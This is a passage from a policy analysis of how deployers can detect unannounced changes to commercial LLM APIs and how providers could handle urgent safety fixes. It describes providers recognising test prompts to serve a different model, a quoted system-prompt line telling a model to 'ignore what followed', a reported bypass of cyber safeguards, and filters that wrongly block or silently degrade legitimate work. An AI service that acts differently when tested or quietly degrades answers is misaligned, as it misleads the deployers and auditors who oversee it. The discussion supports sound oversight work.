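*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does without them. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two best candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied. A model gives each candidate a score, and the odds between two candidates are e^(d/T), where d is the gap between their scores and T is the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. If an update opens a gap of 0.05 between two tied tokens, then at a temperature of 1 the odds move from even to 1.05 to 1, which nobody would notice. At a temperature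 of 0.01, they move to about 148 to 1, so a model that used to alternate between the two tokens now almost always gives the same one.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose answers vary. The researchers picked five, sampled each 50 times as a reference, and sampled each three times at every later check. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model that chose evenly between two tokens would give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. This would happen on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks (0.25⁵).

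In laboratory tests this method ranked changed models above unchanged ones about 90% of the time and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest alternative that also used only text reached 88% and cost $67. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for roughly three-quarters of 131 commercial services. In a separate trial they monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log lists one of them, a redirect on 29 January 2026 from a Mistral model to an entirely different one. Two others may reflect a similar redirect.

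The researchers left out expensive services, so the trial is weak evidence about frontier models. The method also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token.

Either of these cheap tests might not detect the changes the bank fears most. The prompt "x" contains no image, so it would not test a new image encoder, and a safety classifier that had begun to block passport photographs would still let it through. The bank could run a cheap test every hour, but should also send a few of its own documents each day.

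### Changes that affect only some requests

Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that sends some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a quantized copy. When the copy handled a fifth of the requests, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance. Routing faults can affect a much smaller share. Anthropic's 2025 bug affected 0.8% of requests in its early weeks.

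Larger samples help, up to a point. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured simple features such as length. They compared two batches with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of the old texts and 55% of the new ones are under 100 words, the gap at that length is 15 percentage points.

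They mixed texts from two older OpenAI models to imitate a partly completed update. With 11,000 texts in each batch, comparing word counts detected a 3-point difference in the mix 97% of the time, but never a 2-point difference. With 22,000 per batch, it detected a 2-point difference 84% of the time, but never a 1-point difference. The test would therefore probably have missed Anthropic's bug in its first weeks. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) goes further by trying to estimate what share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute model.

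Dima and colleagues also tested a change much like an unannounced edit to a system prompt. They had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews, then added a line that told it to ignore what followed and called it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The new reviews looked normal to a reader, but their average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, and the test easily detected the difference. A line calling the model the brightest and happiest also lowered the score, to 0.48. A few words in a system prompt can therefore measurably change the average across thousands of answers, even if the direction of the change is hard to predict.

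Simpler checks did badly at detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself usually produced at most a family name. On a general knowledge test, a large Llama 3 model scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8%. A deployer might reasonably ignore such a small difference, unless quantization hurt performance on its own task more.

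### Testing every day without constant false alarms

A test with a 5% error level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the bank ran such a test every working day for four weeks, it would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common way of monitoring AI products, which is to repeat a standard test on recent results whenever new data arrive. This method raised false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

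Statisticians have long studied how to detect changes in a stream of data. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this work to language models and describes the basic trade-off between reacting quickly and avoiding false alarms. It points out that the change may be in document retrieval, tools or refusal policy as well as in the model.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, offer a sequential test that lets the tester tolerate some change. It works like a series of bets against the claim that any change is within the tolerance. The tester starts with a stake of 1. For each new prompt, software scores the old version's answer (b) and the new version's answer (b′), for example for toxicity, and multiplies the stake by

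(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to tell the two versions' scores apart, and ε is the tolerance. If the versions are within the tolerance, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can check the stake after every prompt and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches 20. If the stake grew by 1% per prompt, this would take about 300 prompts.

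Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models in small steps and tested for changes in toxicity, with the tolerance set to zero. The test detected even the least altered versions of one model almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and false alarms stayed below 5%. With a tolerance above zero, the test could help a regulator decide whether a change was large enough to need notice. The regulator would first have to work out what a given tolerance means in practice, because it measures the distance between two sets of scores rather than the number of errors, such as misread payslips.

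Monitoring can also go wrong if a company has a second AI model grade its product's answers, as many do, and that model changes without notice. Li suggests regularly having the second model score a fixed set of examples that people have already graded. Since the examples never change, any shift in their scores must come from the grader. In 60 trials with a real change of grader, from one Gemini model to another, the method identified the grader as the cause every time. The bank could do this with a few hundred payslips its clerks had checked by hand.

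### Why a clean result does not prove sameness

Suppose the bank sends 100 harmless requests to each of two versions, and each version refuses two. The observed difference is zero, but with so few requests, the true refusal rate could plausibly have risen by almost 4 percentage points. A provider could therefore pass nearly any comparison by testing too few requests.

The bank can calculate how many prompts it needs. To detect a change from a refusal rate of p₁ to p₂, the number of independent prompts per version is approximately

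n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The error level α is the chance of a false alarm, and 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting a real change of that size. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% error level and 80% power. If refusals rise from 2% to 4%, n is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per version.

If this test finds nothing, the bank can be fairly confident that refusals have not doubled, but they might have risen from 2% to 3%. To show that the rate has stayed about the same, the tester needs an equivalence test. This starts from the assumption that the versions differ by at least a chosen margin, δ, and asks whether the data are strong enough to reject it. The tester has to reject both a rise of δ and a fall of δ. If the true rate is p for both versions, the number of prompts per version is approximately

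n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The same error level and power give z values of 1.645 and 1.28. With a rate of 2% and a margin of 1 percentage point, n is 8.56 × 0.0392 / 0.0001, or about 3,360. Halving the margin would quadruple n to about 13,400.

The two tests place the burden of proof on different sides. A deployer that accuses a provider of hiding a change should have to show a difference, and Richter and colleagues' test suits that purpose. A provider that puts an update in the lowest tier is claiming that nothing important changed, so it should have to pass an equivalence test. Otherwise, a provider could more easily call its updates minor by testing them less.

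Both calculations assume that each request uses a different prompt. Sending 34 prompts 100 times each would also give about 3,400 answers, but would reveal much less about how the model handles other requests. Sending the same prompts to both versions can reduce the number needed. If only 1% of the results change, in equal numbers each way, the bank needs about 860 prompts to show equivalence instead of 3,360. The bank can do this only while it can call both versions, or if it has saved the old version's answers.

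The margin still needs some thought, because even one percentage point would allow a 2% refusal rate to rise by almost half. A model that refuses as often as before may also have become worse at reading payslips.

### Evidence from the provider

A provider could settle many of these doubts by opening some of its records and systems. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
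|---|---|---|
| Content hash for each version | The files behind a version have not changed | Whether the provider reports the hash honestly, and anything outside the hashed files |
| Hardware attestation | A particular server loaded the stated software and weights | How requests reach that server, and filters that run elsewhere |
| Signed change log | The provider made an entry by a certain date and has not altered it since | Whether the entry is true and the log complete |
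| Auditor with inside access | The log matches the internal records the auditor examined | Changes that left no record or fell outside the auditor's remit |

A content hash changes whenever any of the files it is computed from changes. Abraham and Bucknall report that Replicate already uses such hashes and keeps old versions available, so a customer can run an old and a new version side by side. However, the customer cannot compute the hash from the model's answers and has to trust that it matches the version that is running. The hash also does not show how large a change was.

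Hashes can cover parts of the system layer too. The provider could publish separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the safety classifiers and the router's settings without revealing their contents. If the bank's passport photographs suddenly failed, its engineers could see that only the classifier's hash had changed. Hashes would work poorly for a search index that changes every hour.

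Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust the provider. Some recent chips can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot alter. The chip computes a hash of the software and weights as they load, and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. A customer can check the signature, then compare the hash with one the provider has published. If the provider's safety report gave the same hash, the customer could link the running model to the report. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders do this today. An API reply may include a version name, but the provider supplies that name and nobody else can verify it.

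Cai and colleagues tried such protection with a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the chip produced about 3% less text per second, and users waited 16% longer for the first token. This slowdown seems bearable, but the figures may not hold for a frontier model spread across many chips. Customers would also have to trust the chip maker, and providers would need software that outsiders could inspect.

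Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected area, so it would not reveal a change to a classifier on an ordinary server. A router could also send some requests to unprotected machines, unless customers required a valid signature with every answer. To prove the whole service unchanged, a provider would have to put the classifiers and system prompt inside the protected area as well.

A signed change log is much simpler. The provider digitally signs each entry, includes a hash of the previous entry, and sends a copy to an outside party that records the date. The provider then cannot backdate or delete an entry without detection, but it can still leave a change out of the log.

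Outside testers can compare the dates of the changes they detect with the dates in the change log. If the border-input test detected a lasting change on 6 August and the log had no entry for that week, an auditor would have reason to ask questions. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that future research could calculate similar measures over time, such as the share of deployed versions with no entry in the log.

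### What an inside auditor could check

An auditor with access to the provider's systems could answer questions that outsiders cannot. Engineers normally make changes through software that records who changed what and when. The auditor should draw a random sample from these records and look for each change in the public log. Starting from the log would miss unreported changes. If the provider had failed to report 5% of its changes, a sample of 60 would include at least one unreported change about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

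The auditor could also compare the hash of the files used in the safety evaluation with that of the files on the production servers. For a closer check, the auditor could recompute some of the answers that customers received. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes methods that compare batches of text from those that use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. With the weights and the seed, an auditor could check whether a particular answer was consistent with the stated model, which a customer could not do with only the text.

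Inside access is particularly useful for checking the system layer. Abraham and Bucknall could not measure routing because no provider in their sample discloses in its replies which route a request took, and outsiders generally cannot inspect system prompts. An auditor with inside access could examine both, much as the FDA reads a drug supplier's confidential file, and tell deployers whether the provider's notices were accurate without revealing how the classifiers work.

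The auditor would still depend on the provider's records being complete. An auditor who looked only at approved changes would have missed the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. The auditor would need live-server records that individual engineers could not edit. A provider that chose and paid its own auditor could also narrow the audit's scope, so a regulator might want to set a minimum.

### When a provider can recognise the test

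A provider that wanted to deceive testers could treat their requests differently from those of other customers. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known benchmarks, sends matches to the advertised model and uses a cheaper model for everything else. The cheapest tests, such as sending the letter "x" every hour, are also the easiest to recognise because few ordinary customers send such requests. The provider could save its replies to these prompts and keep returning them after an update.

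Chauvin and colleagues argue that special treatment would be risky for providers. It could create inconsistencies that other tests would reveal, and discovery would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This is probably true of large providers with many watchful customers, but less so of an obscure reseller.

Testers can make evasion harder by sending requests that look like normal business. The bank could mix labelled test payslips with real applications, use its ordinary account and vary the timing. A provider could not easily use the old model for these requests without also using it for the bank's real customers.

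Some obstacles to checking may be unintentional. A service that stores answers to save computing power, for example, could hide an update. Chauvin and colleagues report that on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API. This blocked their one-token test on OpenRouter, but they do not show that OpenAI intended it to.

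### Terms of service and a safe harbour

Contracts can also discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they studied restrict benchmarking or have broader terms that could cover it. Cohere's terms prohibit use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict customers from using their services to develop competing products, and a benchmark might count as one. The host Together AI explicitly bans benchmarking.

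Most of these clauses probably would not stop a bank from testing its own document checker, since that is hardly developing a competing model. A university that trains its own models, or a company that sells comparisons of AI services, has more reason to worry. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. That dispute was between two direct rivals, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic auditor. A cautious university lawyer might still advise against the research.

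Providers have plausible reasons for such terms. A rival could use thousands of answers to train its own model, and a badly designed benchmark could mislead customers. Heavy automated testing uses computing power that other customers need. Some outputs also reveal trade secrets. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used log probabilities to work out parts of a closed model's internal structure. Several large providers restricted a related API feature after that kind of research, according to Cai and colleagues. These are good reasons to ban copying and limit the number of requests, but not to ban checking whether a model has changed.

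Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour that would legally protect people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. They compare it to existing protections in copyright, financial regulation and whistleblowing. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period.

The condition about commercial aims would exclude the bank, which tests the model to protect its own business. Deployers would need a separate right to test the services they pay for and to share the results with a regulator. The protection should also prevent a provider from closing a tester's account in retaliation, since researchers who lose access can't run the tests even if they are protected from lawsuits.

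Testers could notify the provider after collecting the answers but before publishing, so that it has a chance to point out mistakes, such as a wrong temperature setting. If they had to warn the provider before they began, it could take special care with their requests.

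## Urgent safety fixes

A provider can easily give two weeks' notice before replacing an image encoder, but if it learns that criminals are using its model to write ransomware, it will want to change the model the same day.

But a hurried fix can hurt customers who have done nothing wrong. The quickest way to stop misuse is often to tighten a safety classifier, and a classifier that blocks requests about ransomware will probably block some from the people who defend hospitals against it. A filter meant to stop poisoners could also stop a pharmacist from checking whether a dose is dangerous.

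Even when a filter is accurate, most of the requests it blocks can be legitimate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter blocks 99% of malicious requests and 0.2% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 malicious ones and about 2,000 legitimate ones, so roughly 95% of the blocks are mistakes. These mistakes mainly affect deployers whose ordinary work resembles the misuse the filter targets. The bank's document checker might see none of them, while a security company could lose a noticeable share of its requests.

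### Fields that act first and report afterwards

Drug makers use CBE-0 supplements to strengthen safety warnings without waiting for FDA approval. Under section 314.70(c)(6)(iii) of the Code of Federal Regulations, the maker must have "newly acquired information". To add a new warning, the maker's evidence that the drug causes the harm must also meet FDA's standard for labels. Makers can also use these supplements to strengthen instructions for safe dosing and delete false claims about what the drug does.

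A maker generally can't use this route to soften a warning and must get approval first. It also needs prior approval to change the Highlights, the summary at the top of the label, even if the change would make the drug safer to use.

The US Supreme Court considered what this freedom implies in Wyeth v. Levine (2009). Diana Levine lost her right forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her arm and it entered an artery. The label warned of this danger but did not tell clinicians to use a slower drip instead. Wyeth argued that federal law protected it from Levine's claim because FDA had approved the label. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three, partly because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA. Under the ruling, makers can still use this defence if they have clear evidence that FDA would have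 rejected the change.

An emergency route for AI could have a similar effect. If a provider were allowed to fix a dangerous behaviour at once, it could not easily blame a notice period for failing to do so. Fear of liability could also lead the provider to block too much, since a patient harmed by a missing warning is more likely to sue than a customer who got an unnecessary refusal.

The EU has a separate procedure for urgent changes to medicines. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1234/2008* (2008) defines an urgent safety restriction as an interim change to a medicine's authorisation, made because of new information about its safe use. Article 22, in the consolidated text published by EUR-Lex (2025), requires a company that takes such a restriction on its own initiative to inform the regulators "forthwith". If the regulators do not object within 24 hours of being informed, the restriction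 counts as accepted. The company must apply for an ordinary variation within 15 days of starting the restriction.

Suppose new reports link high doses of a painkiller to heart failure. The company could tell regulators on Monday that it was lowering the maximum dose, and if they raised no objection by Tuesday, they would have tacitly accepted the change. The company would then agree with them on when the restriction takes effect, and make the full case for it in the later application. Regulators can also impose a restriction themselves if the company does nothing.

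The FDA generally does not review a medical device patch in advance if the patch only strengthens cybersecurity. Its 2016 guidance also relaxes a reporting requirement for more serious vulnerabilities if the maker knows of no deaths or serious injuries from them and belongs to a group that shares security information. The maker must also tell customers within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability and distribute a tested fix within 60. The first message should describe interim protections. For example, a hospital might disconnect an infusion pump from its network while the maker tests the patch. An AI provider could also warn deployers before it has a fix, if they could protect themselves by switching off a tool.

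From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products and software to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from feature updates. Customers can then install a fix without having to test new features too. An AI provider could separate a classifier fix fairly easily, because it can change the classifier without changing the model. A fix to the model's weights would be harder to separate, because training a model out of one behaviour can alter others.

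The Act's reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. In justified cases, manufacturers will be able to delay publishing the details until users have had a chance to install the fix. A model that customers reach only over the internet may fall outside the Act, but the Act's timetable would suit such a model well.

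### What AI companies told their customers

OpenAI announced one safety change several weeks before making it. On 2 September 2025, it said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It gave no start date.

By the end of the month, users of GPT-4o were complaining about changed responses. Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on 28 September. Turley said that OpenAI had begun testing the router, which worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

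A month later, OpenAI published measurements in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that responses from an updated GPT-5 fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often across several mental health areas. On a test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that met the standards rose from 77% to 91%. These figures describe the updated model, not the router. OpenAI acknowledged that catching rare cases means accepting some false alarms, but it did not report how often the router switched conversations unnecessarily.

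OpenAI could safely have announced the start date, because there were no attackers to tip off. All three announcements are also about ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not say in them whether API customers should expect anything similar.

Users complained in 2026 that Anthropic's misuse filters blocked legitimate work. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, came with classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity requests. According to AppSec Santa (2026), they stopped a defender from investigating a worm that targeted Claude Code. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block on a question about new settings in git, a tool that tracks changes to code. Ten days before the release, PiunikaWeb (2026) had reported that blocked researchers had to restart whole sessions. These individual complaints do not show how common wrongful blocks were,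 but in each case the user could see that a filter was responsible.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June was less open. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that a 319-page safety document disclosed a hidden safeguard, which would silently downgrade requests that seemed to concern the development of advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). A deployer whose requests were affected would have received worse answers without knowing why.

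Anthropic's developer account defended hiding the safeguards in a post that frb relayed in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. The company still reversed its policy a day after the launch. It apologised and promised that flagged API requests would return a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought the company should have dropped this category of refusals.

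Two days after that reversal, customers lost access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that an export-control order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day, but deployers that relied on Fable 5 had to find another model that evening.

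The government was concerned about a reported way round the model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the reported case. If so, the shutdown denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion and gives only one side of the dispute, but it is sensible to compare a model with other available tools before cutting off every customer.

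The same announcement, made on 30 June, a day before Fable 5 returned, introduced a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users would see a message when a request was flagged, and Opus 4.8 would handle it instead. Deployers therefore knew which work to retest and what a block would look like, but not how much more often blocks would occur, so a coding company could not estimate the effect without trying the model.

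API customers can now detect individual blocks quite easily. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request returns a normal response, not an error, with a field that marks the refusal and often another that names the policy area. Software that checks only for errors could therefore miss the refusal and record an empty answer. Deployers can have the API retry on a model that Anthropic recommends, or they can list up to three permitted models, which lets them use a fallback they have already tested. But these fields cover only one request, so a deployer can't learn from them that the filter became stricter on a particular day.

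### A plan made before the emergency

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for fixing dangerous models after release, lists five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, limiting its capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. Some of these affect deployers more than others. A new output filter may affect thousands of a bank's customers, so a provider should check whether it would be enough to close a criminal's account, which changes nothing for the bank.

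Their process has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery. Much of the help for deployers comes during preparation. The provider and its safety-critical customers agree in advance on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts allow the provider to make corrections, and uptime guarantees include exceptions, so the provider does not feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. During an incident, the provider contacts safety-critical customers first.

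*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later included this process in a broader plan for layered defences, but the plan concerns catastrophic risks, and O'Brien and colleagues illustrate it with invented scenarios. They also leave open what the law should require providers to tell customers, which an emergency route within a tiered notice duty would have to specify.

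### An emergency route

The route needs a narrow definition. An update should qualify only if all three of these conditions hold:

- New information shows that the model is causing or enabling serious harm, or is likely to do so soon.
- Waiting for the ordinary notice period would probably allow more of that harm.
- The update does nothing except reduce the harm, and is as narrow as the provider can make it in the time available.

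Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks could help with the first two. It rates a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class. The fix for a technique that adds nothing to what a free model can do could usually wait for ordinary notice. Providers would need a second scale for harms without an attacker, such as a model that begins giving patients dangerous advice.

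Anyone at the provider should be able to raise an alarm, but only a few named people should be able to approve an urgent update. At least one of them must always be on call. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the head of the security team shuts a model down before dawn because the executives are asleep. A senior officer outside the product and sales teams could then confirm any such decision within a day. A regulator should also be able to demand an urgent fix, as EU medicines regulators can, but it should have to give reasons.

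Customers would get a notice by the time the fix takes effect. It would describe which requests might now fail, which versions are affected, how often ordinary requests failed in tests, what a refusal looks like and how to report a mistake. It would not explain the attack or the exact blocking rule. The regulator would receive those details in confidence and have 24 hours to object.

Within 15 days, the provider would publish a full report with the measured effects on customers. It could leave out details that would still help attackers, but the regulator would have to approve each extension to withhold them beyond 30 days. The fix would also expire after 30 days unless the provider had justified keeping it and put it through the ordinary tiers. Without an expiry date, a filter written in one night could easily stay for years because nobody had a reason to review it.

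### An invented case, hour by hour

In this example, the provider of the bank's model discovers an attack on Tuesday 9 March 2027. The provider's other customers include a security company that uses the model to analyse suspicious files for hospitals.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 01:40 | A hospital reports ransomware that appears to contain code from the model. The provider's on-call safety lead finds matching requests in the logs. |
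| 02:30 | The lead closes the accounts responsible. Within half an hour, new accounts are making similar requests. |
| 03:15 | The lead records why the three conditions hold and wakes the officer who must confirm the decision. |
| 04:00 | Engineers test a stricter classifier on 100,000 saved requests. It blocks 0.2% overall, but 6% of those from security companies. |
| 04:45 | The provider phones a short list of safety-critical customers and sends the regulator the confidential details. |
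| 05:30 | The classifier takes effect for every version, including pinned snapshots. All customers receive the notice. |
| Wednesday, 04:45 | The regulator's 24 hours end without an objection. |
| Friday 12 March | A narrower classifier cuts wrongful blocks at security companies to 1%. Customers receive a second notice. |
| 24 March | The provider publishes its full report. |
| 8 April | The classifier expires unless the provider has justified keeping it. |

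The notice at 05:30 could be short. In it, the provider might say that requests about malware or encrypting files may fail, that each refusal will carry the code "cyber", and that it expects no effect on document reading. The bank's engineers could run a few hundred saved applications before the branches open, see no refusals and return to their other work.

The security company sends 4,000 requests a day, so it should expect about 240 wrongful blocks. Because the provider phoned at 04:45, the company's software is already sending refused requests to an older model that the company tested months ago. For three days, analysts get slower and somewhat weaker answers instead of refusals. Without the call, they might have spent the first hours of a ransomware outbreak trying to work out why the model was refusing their requests.

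The testing at 04:00 takes 45 minutes, during which the attack continues. The delay seems worth it here because the provider needs the resulting 6% figure to know whom to phone. If the model were directing a live attack on a power grid, the provider should block it before testing.

The security company would also want an exemption from the filter. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers a similar exemption to approved security professionals. As of October, Anthropic aimed to decide on requests for defensive access within two days and for offensive testing within two weeks, though decisions on offensive testing were taking longer. Neither timeline would help at 05:30, so companies that do this work need approval before an emergency. Some requests stay blocked even for approved companies. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gave developing ransomware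 code as an example of a use that self-service applications could not unlock.

Exemptions are harder to arrange when a deployer stands between the provider and the user. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a blocked user said Anthropic had told them to apply through Cursor, which did not yet offer a way to apply. Anthropic's programme now accepts applications through outside platforms. But using an exemption in a product for customers requires separate approval, and in October Anthropic was not yet accepting products whose users can prompt the model directly. If the security company offered hospitals a chatbot, it would need another fallback.

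### Ordinary changes labelled urgent

A provider should never be able to call an update urgent because of cost savings or a missed launch date. Similarly, when a drug maker requests faster review because delay would cause extraordinary hardship, FDA is most likely to agree after a fire or another event the maker could not have planned for.

Mixed motives are harder to handle. To explain Fable 5's limits on AI development, the company cited both national security and its terms of service, which forbid customers from using the model to build competing systems. A provider could describe such a limit as a safety measure when it also protects the provider's business. The third condition would help, because a fix that restricted more than the harm required would fail it. The provider would then have to give the ordinary tiered notice for the commercial restriction.

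The requirement for new information could also delay urgent fixes. If a provider had ignored a dangerous flaw for two months, making it wait another two weeks would leave people at risk for longer. The provider should be allowed to fix the flaw immediately, but its report should include the date it first learned of the problem so that regulators can penalise the earlier delay.

Each provider should also publish how many urgent updates it makes and how many it later withdraws. Auditors could then start with the providers that use the urgent route most often. Frequent use would not prove abuse, since a widely used model attracts more attacks.

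### Early warnings can leak

Customers called at 04:45 could leak the warning. If each independently had a 1% chance of doing so, calling 10 would lead to a leak about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and calling 500 would make one almost certain. The call list should therefore be short and include only customers whose failure could quickly hurt someone, so the bank can wait for the general notice.

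The content of the warning matters as well. An attacker who reads "Malware analysis may fail from 05:30" gets less than an hour's notice that a block is coming, and doesn't learn how it works or how to get round it. Software companies already share confidential information about vulnerabilities before publishing it, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting this practice for AI. They note one difficulty: a provider may need to warn competitors that have similar models.

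Providers sometimes have reason to keep the block itself secret. O'Brien and colleagues note that defenders may want to watch an attacker who does not know they have been detected. But a provider can usually do this by applying a hidden measure to the suspect's account. It does not have to silently degrade answers for everyone whose work looks similar, as Fable 5's original safeguard could have done.

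### Whether a pinned version can refuse a patch

A deployer that pins a snapshot has asked the provider not to change it, so an urgent update breaks an expectation the deployer may have paid for. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, automatic security updates for ordinary software will be on by default where appropriate, but users must be able to opt out of them or postpone them temporarily.

Letting people decline an update works when they bear most of the risk. Someone who leaves a laptop unpatched mainly endangers their own files, though infected machines can harm others. Without a misuse filter, the people at risk are the targets of attacks. If pinned snapshots were exempt from the filter, criminals could ask for the old snapshot. Deployers should not be able to refuse this kind of fix, although trusted customers could apply for exemptions. In an extreme case, even those exemptions might have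 to end. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the provider also removes access for approved customers because attackers could take over their accounts.

A different rule would suit fixes that protect the deployer's own users. Suppose a model sometimes tells patients to take too much paracetamol, and the provider corrects this with a new system prompt. A medical company may already check every dose with separate software. For that company, the new prompt could be riskier than the original fault, because nobody has tested how it affects advice about emergencies. The company should be able to postpone the fix for a fixed period if it accepts responsibility in writing and shows the provider that it already has a safeguard.

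The provider should also record the fix under the snapshot's name. A deployer could then cite "March snapshot, classifier of 9 March" in its test records, and an auditor could see that later results came from a changed service.

### Removing or loosening the fix

Undoing an update changes the model's behaviour again. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o after three days, the rollback was unlikely to surprise many people, because they had used the earlier version the week before. Had it waited three months, deployers would have rewritten prompts and retrained staff around the new behaviour. Providers could use the emergency route for a rollback whenever the current version is causing serious harm. Otherwise, it seems reasonable to let them restore the previous version without ordinary notice for perhaps a week after an update.

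Providers need to give notice when they loosen a filter, even if almost everyone welcomes the change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with nearly all biology questions blocked because it could not yet distinguish dangerous research from harmless questions precisely enough. On 7 August, the company announced a more precise classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms and laboratory results itself instead of passing them to another model, most recently Opus 5.

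This was a large improvement for users with ordinary health questions. But if a medical company had set up automatic fallback and tested its product in July, many of the answers its clinicians approved would have come from the fallback model. After the update, Fable 5 would answer the same questions, perhaps better on average and perhaps with different mistakes. Anthropic's public announcement came on the day of the change, so a company that relied on the announcement had no time to retest beforehand.

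Drug law offers a useful model, since it lets a manufacturer strengthen a warning at once but normally requires approval to weaken it. An AI provider could likewise tighten a filter through the emergency route and give ordinary notice before loosening it. If a filter is itself causing serious harm, for example by blocking advice about overdoses, the provider should be able to loosen it through the emergency route too, with the same notice and later report as for a tightening.

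## Whether a legal duty would work better than contracts

Deployers have to do their own testing when a model changes, whatever the law requires, because the provider does not have their documents or users. The disagreement is over how deployers should find out about the change.

A general law could require frontier providers to send tiered notices to all their business customers. The main argument for it is that it would save time overall. Suppose a provider needs 40 hours to write a notice. Without the notice, 5,000 deployers might each spend two hours looking for a fault in their own code, which adds up to 10,000 hours. Under a general duty, a shop with no lawyers would also get notice as early as a bank would.

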